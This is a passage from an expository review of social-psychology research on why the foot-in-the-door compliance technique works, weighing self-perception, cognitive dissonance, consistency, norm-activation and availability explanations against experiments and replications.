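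| Group | Overall | People with a high self-rating | People with a low self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 32% volunteer | 50% | 24% |
| Signers | 50% volunteer | 68% | 32% |

The overall rates almost exactly match those in the real experiment. Signing raises the self-ratings, and in both groups people with high ratings volunteer about twice as often as people with low ones. If the groups were of equal size, an ordinary linear mediation analysis would attribute nearly a third of the petition's effect to the change in self-rating, although the true share is zero. Existing generosity could mislead the analysis in the same way as warm feeling, since people who were already generous would tend both to rate themselves highly and to volunteer. *Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs* warns that leaving out such variables typically leads to overstatement.

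Small samples make this worse. With 50 people in each group, for example, an observed difference of 19 percentage points in volunteering could plausibly reflect a true difference of anywhere from 0 to 38, and the indirect effect is the product of two uncertain estimates. Studies that overestimate the indirect effect are also the most likely to find it significant. *Sleep and Pain*, a review of mediation research in medicine, found that most of the studies it covered had fewer than 150 participants, yet nearly all reported significant mediation. It concluded that the effects might be overestimated. A larger sample would reduce this problem by making the estimate more precise, but it would not correct the error caused by the warm feeling in the example.

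Fennis and colleagues used the same method to support a different explanation. They think that self-control is a limited resource and that answering demanding questions uses some of it up, leaving people less able to refuse. In one of their experiments, 37 students answered ten questions about consumer taxes for the Dutch tax authority. Half got hard questions, such as how to stop people from filing late without fining them. The others got easy ones, such as what first came to mind when they thought of the authority. The researchers measured self-control with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring what the word says. The target request was to take part in the authority's future research. Fennis and colleagues concluded that weakened self-control accounted for the difference in agreement.

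They also reinterpret the involvement experiments in this way, since explaining one's reasons or persuading one's family is tiring. But tiredness can hardly explain why Burger and Caldwell's participants said yes two days later. A later replication across 36 laboratories, led by Vohs herself, also found little sign that self-control runs down like this. If mediation analysis can give a significant result for such a doubtful explanation, a significant result for self-image is weak evidence on its own.

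Researchers would learn more by randomly assigning people to treatments that change their self-image and seeing whether compliance follows. Two of the studies described above come close to this, but their results conflict. Burger and Caldwell's praise raised both altruism ratings and volunteering. Gorassini and Olson's social approval raised helpfulness ratings, but the ratings didn't predict compliance. The results may differ because telling someone that she is a helpful person is a stronger treatment than approving of what she did. Or praise may increase compliance in another way, such as by giving her a reputation to keep, and raise the self-rating as a by-product. Gorassini and Olson's result weakens the self-perception explanation somewhat more than Burger and Caldwell's supports it, because a self-image that drives compliance should do so however it came about.

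### Whether the questionnaire creates the change

Dolinski has another doubt about Burger and Caldwell's result. Researchers have found a change in self-image only when they measured it straight after the favour, never later, such as the next day. The change may fade quickly, or the questionnaire may create it. Answering questions about altruism makes people examine their own character, which they might never do after signing a petition in the street.

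There is some precedent for the idea that a questionnaire can change the people who answer it. *Walking the walk?*, which concerns pledges to vote, describes theories on which people who predict that they will do something become more likely to do it. Psychologists call this the self-prophecy or mere-measurement effect. However, the more recent evidence from elections is mixed, so questionnaires may not reliably change people.

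Measurement alone also can't explain why signers and controls differed. A mediation analysis needs self-ratings from both groups, so the controls must have been thinking about their altruism too. But the questionnaire could have magnified the difference. A person who has just signed a petition for the homeless has a good example to draw on when she rates her own altruism, and she may then remember her rating better than she would have remembered the petition. On this view, the self-perception is genuine, but the researchers prompted it.

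The foot-in-the-door effect doesn't depend on such prompting. Freedman and Fraser found it in Palo Alto women who had answered questions about soap and had not rated themselves. Dolinski's objection therefore casts little doubt on the effect, but more on generalizing from Burger and Caldwell's participants to other people. Those participants may have said yes because of how they saw themselves, while the Palo Alto women said yes for some other reason. To check this, researchers could give the altruism scale to a random half of the signers and a random half of the controls, then see whether the petition raised volunteering by the same amount with and without the scale.

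### Whether one yes could survive the week

Even if a favour changes the self-image, the change has to last until the target request. Dolinski's diaries recorded 9 to 12 requests a day, which suggests that other requests would soon overwhelm the change. The control group gets such requests too, so they needn't erase the difference between the groups, but it is unclear how much of that difference would survive.

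Suppose that a woman's view of her own helpfulness is a running average of how often she says yes, in which each new request counts for a fixed share *w* and everything earlier shrinks to make room. She starts at 70%. Granting the experimenter's small request raises the average by 30 × *w* points. After *n* more requests, the difference between her and an otherwise identical woman who never got the experimenter's call is:

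30 × *w* × (1 − *w*)ⁿ points

The everyday requests, and the answers to them, are the same for both women and cancel out, as the reply to Dolinski requires. With 45 requests in between, roughly the number that the diaries imply for a typical experiment, this is what remains:

| Weight of each new request | Rise right after the favour | Difference after 45 more requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.19 points |
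| 2% | 0.6 points | 0.24 points |
| 5% | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 3.0 points | 0.03 points |

The difference never disappears, but no more than about a quarter of a point remains, whatever weight people give each request. If they give each one a lot of weight, the favour changes their self-image noticeably, but later requests mostly erase the change. If they give each one little weight, the change lasts but is very small from the start. A shift this small can't plausibly explain a rise in agreement of 9 to 17 points, let alone 19.

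Defenders of self-perception therefore have to show either that the experimenter's request affects self-image far more than an ordinary request does, or that it changes a self-label too specific for most everyday requests to affect. Dolinski denies the first. A petition about homelessness might affect self-image that much, but eight questions in a telephone survey probably wouldn't.

Dolinski's diaries also contain a small test of the theory, which he doesn't pursue. If each yes makes a person see herself as more helpful, and so more likely to grant the next request, her yeses should come in runs. He found that refusals were scattered at random among the agreements. But the first diary study covered only about 450 requests, so students could have been up to about nine percentage points more likely to agree after a yes than after a no without the difference being distinguishable from chance.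 The requests also ranged from telling someone the time to buying something unwanted from a street seller, and that much variation would hide a small effect of the previous answer.

The length of the delay gives a better check. If everyday requests gradually weaken people's general belief that they are helpful, the foot-in-the-door effect should be weaker after a week than after an hour. In the running average above, with a weight of 5%, about 60% of the initial rise would remain after ten further requests, or roughly one day, and only 10% after 45. Yet the delay made no difference in the 1984 meta-analysis. A comparison of such varied experiments could have missed a moderate decline, but is unlikely to have missed one this steep. What produces the effect doesn't seem to weaken with further requests, so it is probably either a narrower self-label than "I am helpful" or something other than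 a self-image, such as a belief about the cause or about what helping is like.

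## Consistency motives and commitment

A woman who answered a caller's questions about soap might let his colleagues search her cupboards three days later because refusing would be out of keeping with what she had already done. Her opinion of herself needn't have changed at all. Psychologists call this a consistency motive, but they have used the idea to cover several different things:

- Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. People try to get rid of it, often by changing the attitude.
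- A preference for consistency is a personality trait. Some people like their beliefs, words and actions to match, and others don't much care.
- A wish to look consistent concerns what other people think, so it needs an audience.
- Commitment ties a person to one particular decision, task or person.

Suppose a woman privately signs a petition she agrees with, and a week later a stranger who knows nothing about it asks her for a donation. She has no appearance to keep up, made no promise, and felt no discomfort about signing. Only a general preference for consistency could affect her answer. If the man with the petition had watched her sign and asked for the donation on the spot, she might also have worried about how a refusal would look.

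### Paying people to lie

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that two thoughts that don't fit together, such as "that was boring" and "I told someone it was fun", create an unpleasant state that people try to end. Cooper (2019) explains in *Cognitive Dissonance* that Festinger's earlier theory of social comparison dealt with people whose attitudes differ from those of others, and that Festinger came to find it too narrow.

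The theory's best-known test is the experiment with payments of $1 and $20 mentioned earlier. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male Stanford students spend half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that his usual assistant couldn't come, and hired some of the men to tell the next participant, who was actually a student working for the researchers, that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each man was in asked him to rate the experience from −5 to +5.

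| Question | Not hired | Hired for $20 | Hired for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the tasks interesting and enjoyable? | −0.45 | −0.05 | +1.35 |
| Would you like to take part in a similar experiment? | −0.62 | −0.25 | +1.20 |

In Festinger's theory, the amount of dissonance depends on D ÷ (D + C), where D is the weight of everything that clashes with the act and C is the weight of everything that supports it, including payment. If D is 4 for both groups, and C is 1 for the men who were paid $1 to lie and 12 for those who were paid $20, the fraction is 0.80 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. The men who were paid $1 therefore feel more discomfort, which they can reduce by deciding that the tasks were quite interesting.

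The result is less solid than its fame suggests. Each group had only 20 men after Festinger and Carlsmith dropped seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring, so they would presumably have rated it badly. If both had given the lowest possible rating, the $1 group's average would have been about 0.8 instead of 1.35.

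To show that the effect was specific to what the men had lied about, Festinger and Carlsmith also asked them how much they had learned about their own abilities, and found almost no difference between the groups. The groups differed about as much in their willingness to take part in a similar experiment as in their enjoyment, but answers about willingness varied more, so that difference could be due to chance. Festinger and Carlsmith did not test whether the men had become more willing to lie about anything else.

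### Bem's reading, and a proposal to keep both theories

In Bem's rival explanation, the men inferred their opinion of the tasks from what they had said, and discomfort played no role. Bem (1967) had other students listen to a description of one man's part in the experiment and guess his opinion. They too guessed that a man who got $1 had liked the tasks more than a man who got $20, so an observer can reproduce the pattern from a description alone. But by Bem's own account, people rely less on such inferences when they have strong inner cues, and the boredom of an hour with the spools and pegs seems like a strong cue.

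Both theories predict more attitude change for less money, so varying the payment couldn't settle the argument, but varying what people thought was causing their discomfort might. Someone who can blame her discomfort on something else in the room doesn't need to change her attitude to relieve it. If she infers her attitude from her own behaviour, however, it should change anyway.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, used this method to argue that each theory is right about a different range of acts. They distinguished positions that a person finds acceptable, even if they aren't her favourite, from those she rejects. They predicted that endorsing a position she rejects would cause dissonance, while endorsing an acceptable one would lead to self-perception. In their experiment, people who had endorsed a position they rejected changed their attitudes only when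 they couldn't blame any discomfort on an outside source. People who had endorsed an acceptable position changed their attitudes whether or not they could do so.

The proposal predicts this pattern, but *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists the experiment as having 48 participants in six conditions, or eight in each. A pattern that depends on comparing several groups of eight could easily be due to chance. When Ronis and Greenwald questioned the proposal, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain all the existing results. That is a good reason to keep both theories only if the results are sound.

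### Whether a harmless favour could cause dissonance

If the proposal is right, the first request in most foot-in-the-door experiments arouses little dissonance. Researchers choose requests that people won't mind, such as a few questions about soap or a petition for safer roads. The dissonant term in Festinger's formula, D, is then close to zero, so the fraction is too, however good or bad the person's reasons for agreeing.

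Some people may agree to a small request even though they object to it. A man who distrusts charities might sign a charity's petition because he finds it awkward to refuse, then ease his discomfort by deciding that this charity is a good one. That could make him more generous when it asks for money. This can't be the usual explanation, however, because hardly anyone objects to small requests such as answering questions about soap.

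Dissonance could also arise later, when someone considers refusing the target request. A woman who has helped the California Consumers' Group once might feel uncomfortable turning it away. But target requests are large, and she has excellent reasons not to let five or six strange men into her house. In the formula, those reasons make C large and the dissonance small. If this explanation is right, the first favour should work best when the target request is only a little larger, because a refusal would then be harder to justify. That should hold even if the favour didn't change how she sees herself.

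### The 2024 replication

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. In the usual induced-compliance experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. The students who feel free can't attribute the essay to orders, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. Bem's theory predicts the same difference in attitude change, because an order is an outside reason for writing.

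Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their experiment on a 1983 study that had found a very large effect (2.4 standard deviations) with ten people per group. In nearly all the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. A comparison group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to consider. Most students had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure change directly. They recruited 4,898 people and analysed 3,822 after exclusions.

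| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse, argued for the policy | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Told to write, argued for the policy | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Free to refuse, wrote on other topics | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Free choice made no detectable difference to attitudes. Its estimated effect on support for the policy was −0.03 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with effects from −0.10 to 0.04. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated the effect of induced compliance at 0.81. Results varied little between laboratories, so a few badly run sessions are unlikely to have obscured a real effect.

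Writing the essay did make a difference of about half a point on the nine-point scale. Students who wrote about other topics also became a little more favourable, probably because they had started so close to the bottom of the scale that their answers could hardly go down. Vaidis and colleagues think the essay's effect could still be due to dissonance, produced by the inconsistency itself rather than by free choice. The essay writers felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the comparison group, and such feelings play no part in self-perception theory.

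However, people can feel uncomfortable without changing their minds as a result. Among the students who had freely argued for the policy, those who reported more discomfort or conflict supported it less afterwards, and an exploratory mediation analysis found no evidence that these feelings had produced the change. A defender of dissonance theory could answer that the students who changed their minds had relieved their discomfort before anyone asked about it. That is possible, but it would make the theory very hard to test with questionnaires.

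Perhaps the students persuaded themselves. After spending up to five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, they may have found the reasons a bit better than they expected. Festinger and Carlsmith considered and rejected this explanation for their own result, because independent raters found the men in the $1 group no more convincing than those in the $20 group. But the explanation fits the 2024 result well, because both groups of essay writers did the same thinking and their attitudes changed by the same amount.

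### Replies to the replication

The journal published three commentaries. According to Sleegers and colleagues, who answered them on behalf of the replication team, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that the experiment did not create a proper low-choice group. Students who were simply told to write rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, and that much freedom might have been enough for them to feel dissonance too.

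The objection has some force, because modern consent forms repeatedly state that participants can leave. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which people in the low-choice group had felt even freer, yet the researchers had interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. They also point out that psychologists disagree about how choice affects dissonance. If dissonance rises gradually with freedom, a two-point difference should have had some effect. If dissonance appears in full once freedom passes a threshold, both groups might have been above that threshold. Nobody had established one beforehand, so this explanation needs its own experiment.

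Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom of choice. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned how free students felt, so this pattern may have another explanation even though it resembles the classic effect. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students strongly opposed to higher fees may have felt less free while arguing for them and also been less likely to change their minds. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and there the experimenter's reminder raised perceived freedom by two points but didn't change attitudes.

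Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that pandemic precautions, the length of the essays or an unrelated task at the start of the session had interfered. These conditions were the same for students with and without free choice, though they might still have weakened dissonance in everyone. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a short unrelated task can eliminate dissonance, people would rarely experience it in ordinary life, because they are almost always in the middle of something. The third commentary, by Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann, pointed out that little evidence supports the usual excuses for failed replications, such as inexperienced researchers or an unsuitable setting.

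Older studies are weak evidence against the new result. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 earlier studies that varied choice and used an essay, and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. A simple comparison needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the earlier studies had that many, although one had 70, and none had registered its analysis in advance. With such small groups, the studies that found a significant effect would have greatly overestimated it, and researchers may have left many others unpublished.

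### What the replication implies for the foot-in-the-door effect

The replication included no second request, so it can't show that a first favour fails to raise compliance. It also concerned an act that most of the students disliked, whereas people generally don't mind the small favours in foot-in-the-door experiments. Anyone who thinks dissonance was never involved in those favours can accept the result without changing their view.

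Dissonance and self-perception theory both predicted that ordering people to do something would reduce the act's effect on them, but tests of induced compliance with nearly 4,000 people found no such reduction. The self-perception account of the foot-in-the-door effect borrows a similar premise from this older research, that an outside reason weakens what people conclude about themselves from doing a favour. Its supporters can therefore no longer cite induced compliance as a well-established example of the same process, although payment experiments test the premise more directly because they involve favours.

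The effect of writing suggests that some first requests could also work through self-persuasion. In one of the experiments that varied involvement, Tybout had people explain why they were signing a petition, which is rather like writing a short essay in favour of the cause. Those people may have given more help later because they had talked themselves into caring about the cause. If so, their behaviour would have changed only towards that cause. Self-persuasion can't be a general explanation, though, because answering eight survey questions gives a person no comparable reason to think of arguments.

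### People who prefer to be consistent

If a general preference for consistency produces the foot-in-the-door effect, the effect should be stronger in people who care more about consistency. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) developed a questionnaire to measure this preference and found the effect among people with high scores but not among those with low scores. Guadagno and colleagues (2001) found that low scorers could even agree to the target request less often after a first favour than without one.

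A lack of concern for consistency can't explain the reversal, because people who don't care whether their actions match should be unaffected by the first favour. Something else must have made them less willing. They may have felt that they had done their share, or been annoyed at another request. Everyone could have the same reaction, but in people who like to be consistent, that preference could outweigh it. The reversal resembles Burger and Guadagno's finding that a first favour reduced compliance among students with an unclear view of themselves, and some low scorers may also have an unclear view of themselves.

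These studies don't show which consistency motive produces the effect. The questionnaire has items on both liking to be consistent and liking to appear consistent, and a high score could reflect either. The studies also don't separate consistency from self-perception. The self-perception account has to explain why a woman who thinks "I am helpful" would act accordingly, and a preference for consistency would be a good reason. High and low scorers might form the same new self-labels, with high scorers showing the effect because only they act on those labels.

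In Comello and colleagues' fundraiser, the people who gave more after a first request were those with a low to moderate preference for consistency, which is nearly the opposite of what Cialdini and colleagues found. Either result could be due to chance. Researchers also can't randomly assign people a preference for consistency, so high and low scorers may differ in many other ways.

A wish to *look* consistent is easier to test, because it depends on who knows about the first act. It may matter when the same caller rings back, but it explains Snyder and Cunningham's results poorly, because their second request came from an organisation that had no obvious way of knowing how people had answered the first. The badge experiment described earlier also counts against it, since people concerned about their image showed no significant effect.

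### Commitment to a decision or a task

Commitment can work even if a person has no interest in consistency in general. The clearest example is the low-ball procedure, in which someone agrees to a request and then learns that its terms are worse than she thought. Car dealers do this when they offer a good price and then, once the customer has decided to buy, give a reason for raising it.

Cialdini and colleagues (1978) tested the low-ball technique on psychology students by telephone. They asked some to take part in an experiment that began at seven in the morning, and 31% agreed. They asked others only whether they would take part, and told them the time after they had said yes. Of everyone called in this low-ball group, 56% agreed to come. About as many, 53% of the group, turned up, compared with 24% of those told the time at the start. These figures are rough because each group had only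 about 30 students.

The low-ball procedure resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, but the person agrees to only one act. The students had already agreed to take part in the same experiment, so they would have had to go back on their word to avoid it. A woman who has answered some questions about soap has done what she agreed to do, so she breaks no promise by refusing to let men into her house. Researchers also disagree about whether people in the low-ball procedure are bound by their decision or by an obligation to the person who asked. An experiment by Burger and Petty (1981) suggests it is the obligation.

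In the Palo Alto experiment, fewer of the women who had agreed to answer questions but never got to do so were willing to let the men in than of the women who had answered them. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no support to the idea that women complied because of an outstanding promise. If they had, the women who never got to answer should have been the most willing, because they still owed the caller something.

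Commitment to a task is a more plausible explanation when the second request continues the first. In what Burger calls the continued-questions procedure, the requester gets a person to answer a few questions and then asks her to answer more. Having started, she may want to finish, or feel that it would be odd to stop. When Burger combined the relevant experiments in his 1999 review, 53.3% of people agreed to the target request after the first questions, compared with 27.9% of controls, which is a large difference for this literature.

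Part of it comes from the way the results were combined. An overall percentage counts every participant equally, so a study with many controls and few people in the other group has far more influence on one figure than on the other. An invented example shows how badly this can distort a comparison:

| Study | Agreed after a first request | Agreed without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
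| B | 3 of 20 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Combined | 63 of 120 (52.5%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |

The first request had no effect in either study, but the combined figures show a gap of 22.5 points because most of the controls come from study B, where few people agreed to any request.

The study with very unequal groups in Burger's comparison is Allen and colleagues (1980). Without it, about 52% agreed, compared with about 32% in the control group. The gap shrinks from 25 points to about 20, mostly because the control group's agreement rate rises. With groups of equal size, the original gap would correspond to a correlation of about .26, and the smaller one to about .20. The averages in the 1980s meta-analyses were no higher than .17, so the effect of continued questions still looks somewhat larger than usual, but no longer dramatically larger.

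Commitment to a task could reasonably explain why the effect is a few points stronger for continued questions, but these comparisons can't show that it is the right explanation. In this procedure, the same requester usually asks for more of the same thing with little or no delay, which also favours several other explanations. By the time of the target request, the person being asked has learned that the questions are harmless and the requester is pleasant. She may also have put off whatever else she was doing.

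### How far consistency should spread

Whether two acts are inconsistent depends on how the person describes them. A woman can answer questions about soap on Monday and turn away five or six men on Thursday without contradicting herself. The acts begin to conflict if she thinks of the first as "helping the California Consumers' Group" and the second as refusing to help it. If she thinks of the first as "being a helpful person", refusing almost any reasonable request could conflict with it. Which later requests a consistency motive affects therefore depends on what the person is trying to be consistent with.

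| What she is trying to be consistent with | What has to exist first | Requests that should be affected |
|---|---|---|
| A promise or an unfinished task | A yes that she hasn't yet fully acted on | The same act at a higher cost, or more of the same task |
| An attitude to a cause | A favourable view of the cause | Requests that serve that cause, whoever makes them |
| A reputation | Someone who knows about the first act | Requests that this person makes or will hear about |
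| A self-image | A self-label such as "I am helpful" | Any request that the label covers |

The first three rows describe carryover that depends on the situation. A promise stops mattering once the person has kept it, and a reputation for helpfulness doesn't influence her when she deals with strangers who don't know about it. An attitude can last longer and still affect her when someone else makes the next request, but it doesn't carry over to unrelated causes, since caring about road safety is not a reason to donate blood.

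Only consistency with a self-image could produce trait-level carryover, and only if the woman already has a self-label broad enough to cover the unrelated request. Vaidis and colleagues mention that some later versions of dissonance theory make the self central to the discomfort. These versions could explain why a woman who sees herself as helpful dislikes refusing to help a stranger with a pram, but not how she came to see herself that way. They need the earlier favour to have changed her view of herself, which is the step that supporters of self-perception theory have had such trouble demonstrating.

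A desire to be consistent with an existing self-image can't by itself explain the effect. Many of the women in Palo Alto presumably thought of themselves as helpful before anyone telephoned, and this would have been just as true of those who got only the large request. Refusing would have been equally inconsistent with that self-image in both groups. For consistency to explain why one group agreed more often, the questions about soap must have either strengthened the self-image or brought it to mind when the large request came.

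## Norms, available information and trust in the requester

The questions about soap could also have made a woman think about her duty to help others when the large request came. They could have reminded her that the consumers' group seemed to do useful work, or made her surer that the caller wasn't a burglar. In each case, she could have let the men in without changing her view of herself.

Explanations of this kind avoid the main weakness of self-perception theory, that a trivial favour is little evidence of a person's character. A trivial request can still be a good reminder of a duty, and a woman can learn a fair amount about a stranger from a short conversation.

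### The duty to help

Most people believe they ought to help others, but they don't always think about it. Mary Harris proposed the norm-activation explanation in 1972. As Dolinski describes it, granting the first request increases a person's feeling of social responsibility, and the norm of helping those in need then has a greater effect on that person's later behavior.

In *Normative Influences on Altruism* (1977), Shalom Schwartz proposed a general theory that people help partly because they feel morally obliged to act on norms they personally hold. If so, a small request can only bring out an obligation that a person already accepts, and it should not affect someone who has never thought she owed strangers anything.

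Gorassini and Olson similarly concluded that the first request has to activate an attitude the person already holds, and that the person has to see that granting the target request is a way of acting on it. Neither condition requires the person to form a new opinion of themselves.

Norm activation can explain why more demanding first requests don't seem to work better, since a request to answer one question may remind people of their duty to help just as effectively as a request to answer twenty. It can also explain why payment weakens the effect. A person who gets a dollar for signing a petition may treat the exchange as a transaction and think little about her duty to help.

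The explanation also fits the finding in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* that the technique needs a prosocial topic, because a duty to help others doesn't give people a reason to buy a product such as a vacuum cleaner. But a later experiment, *Prosocialness and sequential request compliance techniques*, casts doubt on that finding. It tested competing views of why the topic matters, and found that the prosocialness of the target request influenced compliance but had no demonstrable effect on how well the foot-in-the-door technique worked. If a first request works by reminding people of their duty to help, it should increase compliance more when the target request would help someone than when it would help nobody.

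This is weak evidence against norm activation, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size, and the foot-in-the-door effect is already hard to detect.

### Being one of many signers, or the only one

The best evidence that norms matter comes from two experiments in William DeJong's *Consensus Information and the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* (1981), which tested self-perception theory. Participants signed a petition and learned either that almost everyone signed it or that they were the only one who had.

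If people learn about themselves from what they do, the lone signers should have learned more, because signing a petition that everyone else turned down suggests that a person really cares. DeJong therefore expected them to help more later. By the earlier calculation, if 5% of helpful people and 1% of unhelpful people would sign such an unpopular petition, a woman who starts with a 0.5 probability of being helpful should move to 0.83 after signing it, compared with 0.51 after a favour that nearly everybody grants.

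He found the opposite. People who had heard that almost everyone signs were more likely to help later, but people who thought they were the only signer were not.

A norm explains this easily. If almost everyone signs, agreeing to such requests is normal, and people should probably agree to the next one too. Someone who was the only person to sign has learned that people normally refuse, and may feel that she was somewhat too easily persuaded. Burger includes conformity among the processes that can affect compliance in these experiments.

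Gorassini and Olson's results make this a bigger problem for self-perception theory. Much the same information made people rate themselves as *less* helpful in their experiments but made people help *more* in DeJong's. So the information seems to affect self-image and compliance in opposite directions. That conclusion rests on separate studies with different requests, and it would be much firmer if one experiment had found both results.

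DeJong's experiments show that information about other people can outweigh whatever a signer concludes about herself, but they don't show that norm activation causes the ordinary foot-in-the-door effect. DeJong told people what others did, whereas the caller in the Palo Alto soap survey didn't. Hearing that everybody signs might also influence someone who has signed nothing herself. And the information may have changed people's opinion of the cause, since a petition that nobody else will sign looks rather dubious.

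Kilbourne and Kilbourne (1984), in *Norms of Social Conduct and the Foot-in-the-Door*, divided 160 people into four groups and looked for norms in the excuses and justifications they gave for complying or not. People who got only a small request tended to agree and to justify having done so. This is reasonable evidence that people know which answer others expect, but weaker evidence that the norm produced the answer, because people can make up an acceptable reason after they have decided.

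### Why a reminder may not be enough

The biggest problem for norm activation is that the target request also reminds people of the norm. A caller who asks for help with a food drive brings up the duty to help far more directly than a petition signed two days earlier could. The control group hears the same request, so norm activation can explain the effect only if the earlier request makes the norm more prominent than the caller's request does alone.

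Refusals are also hard to explain by a norm becoming prominent. A request for help should remind people of their duty whether or not they grant it, and that reminder should make them more likely to agree later. Yet the people who turned down Snyder and Cunningham's 50-question survey showed no sign of this increase. Perhaps refusing gives people practice in explaining why the duty doesn't apply to them. If so, the explanation must also assume that people remember their reasons for saying no.

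Delay is another difficulty, because a reminder on Monday is unlikely to still be on a person's mind on Thursday, but the foot-in-the-door effect doesn't seem to fade that fast.

Norm activation is most believable in situations like the one in an experiment by Dolinski (2000). A young man stopped people in a Polish city and asked the way to Zubrzyckiego Street, which didn't exist, so they couldn't help him. About 100 metres further on, a young woman with a heavy bag asked them to watch it for a few minutes while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of those who had tried to give directions, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who hadn't met the man.

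The two requests came from different people and involved different tasks, and neither served a cause. Their only clear similarity was that a stranger needed help. The second request also came soon enough after the first that the duty to help could still be on people's minds. But self-perception can also explain the result, because someone who has stopped and tried to help may think of herself as helpful even if she didn't succeed.

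How far the effects of activating a norm should spread depends on the norm. A general duty to help covers nearly everyone in need, including people who haven't asked for anything, so activating it could make people more helpful in a very wide range of situations for a few minutes. Researchers could mistake this brief effect for a change of character if they didn't measure helping again the next day.

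A norm can instead be a belief about how others respond to one kind of request, such as "people around here sign petitions." A person can hold this belief for years without thinking about it. It should affect her whenever someone hands her a petition, but it gives her no reason to help a stranger with a pram. DeJong's results are mostly evidence for this narrower kind of norm. Neither kind readily explains a lasting change in how someone responds to unrelated people and tasks.

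### What comes to mind when a person decides

People decide whether to grant a request based on what comes to mind at the time, rather than everything they know about it. Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983), in *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness*, used this idea to explain why making two requests sometimes raises compliance, sometimes lowers it and sometimes has no effect. They wrote for marketing researchers and wanted to predict when the technique would work. They reported four experiments that supported their predictions.

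When a consumers' group calls a woman to ask her some questions, she may think briefly about why she is agreeing or refusing. If she agrees, she may think that the group seems worthwhile, the questions are short and the caller is polite. If she refuses, she may think about how busy she is and how many of these calls she gets. When the group rings again, she may find those thoughts easier to remember, even if she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

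A small change in what comes to mind could be enough to explain the average effect. Suppose a person has equally many reasons to accept and to refuse, thinks of three of them, and agrees if at least two are favourable. If each is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, she agrees half the time. Now suppose that an earlier yes makes favourable reasons half as likely again to come to mind, so that each has a 60% chance of being favourable. Her chance of agreeing is then:

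3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

That is a rise of about 15 points, near the top of the range found in the meta-analyses. The numbers are invented, but they show that this explanation can hold even if people haven't reached a strong conclusion about anything.

Unlike norm activation, availability also explains why refusing one request should make a person less willing to agree to the next. Snyder and Cunningham's results fit this explanation well, since people who refused to answer the 50 questions would already have had reasons for refusing surveys in mind when another surveyor called.

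One way to test the explanation is to examine the thoughts themselves, as Jacob Hornik did in a 1988 article on thoughts as mediators of compliance with multiple requests. The journal later published a correction, *Erratum to 'Cognitive thoughts mediating compliance in multiple request situations'* (Hornik, 1997). Evidence about thoughts has the same limitation as Burger and Caldwell's mediation analysis. People already inclined to agree will tend to have favourable thoughts, so a link between thoughts and compliance doesn't show that the thoughts came first.

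### Similarity and delay

If availability explains the effect, the effect should be strongest when the two requests concern the same subject. Favourable thoughts about road safety are of little use to someone deciding whether to give blood. The effect should also fade over time, because recent thoughts are easier to recall than old ones.

The evidence on similarity is mixed. Seligman and colleagues found no advantage for requests on the same issue, which counts against availability. But when the requests concerned the same issue, a persuasive message and a small request had a cumulative effect. This fits availability if both gave people favourable thoughts about the issue, but it would also be expected if both made people care more about it.

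The evidence on delay is worse for the explanation. In the three-thoughts example, if the advantage of favourable reasons shrinks from 50% to 10% over several days, the chance of agreeing falls from 65% to 54%, and most of the effect disappears. The 1984 meta-analysis found no such decline.

A defender could reply that the target request revives the earlier thoughts. Someone who hasn't thought about homelessness since signing a petition on Tuesday may well remember signing it when a caller mentions homelessness on Thursday. This is plausible, and researchers could test it. If it is right, delay should matter little when the requests are similar, because the later one is a good reminder, and much more when they are not.

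In a related account of self-perception, Dolinski suggests that people usually grant easy requests automatically, without wondering why. Only when a harder request comes do they stop to think, and then they may remember the earlier favour and conclude that they are the kind of person who does such things. His version avoids the problem that a new self-label would have to survive dozens of everyday requests, because only the memory of the favour has to last. But it also makes self-perception depend on whether that memory is available. If people remember the favour only when the later request resembles it, the effect should be confined to similar requests, even if the self-label they then form is broad.

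James Cantrill and David Seibold (1986) proposed that people remember how easy the earlier request was. People often can't tell whether watching a stranger's bag for five minutes is a lot to ask. Someone who recently granted a similar request without much trouble may assume that this one will be easy too.

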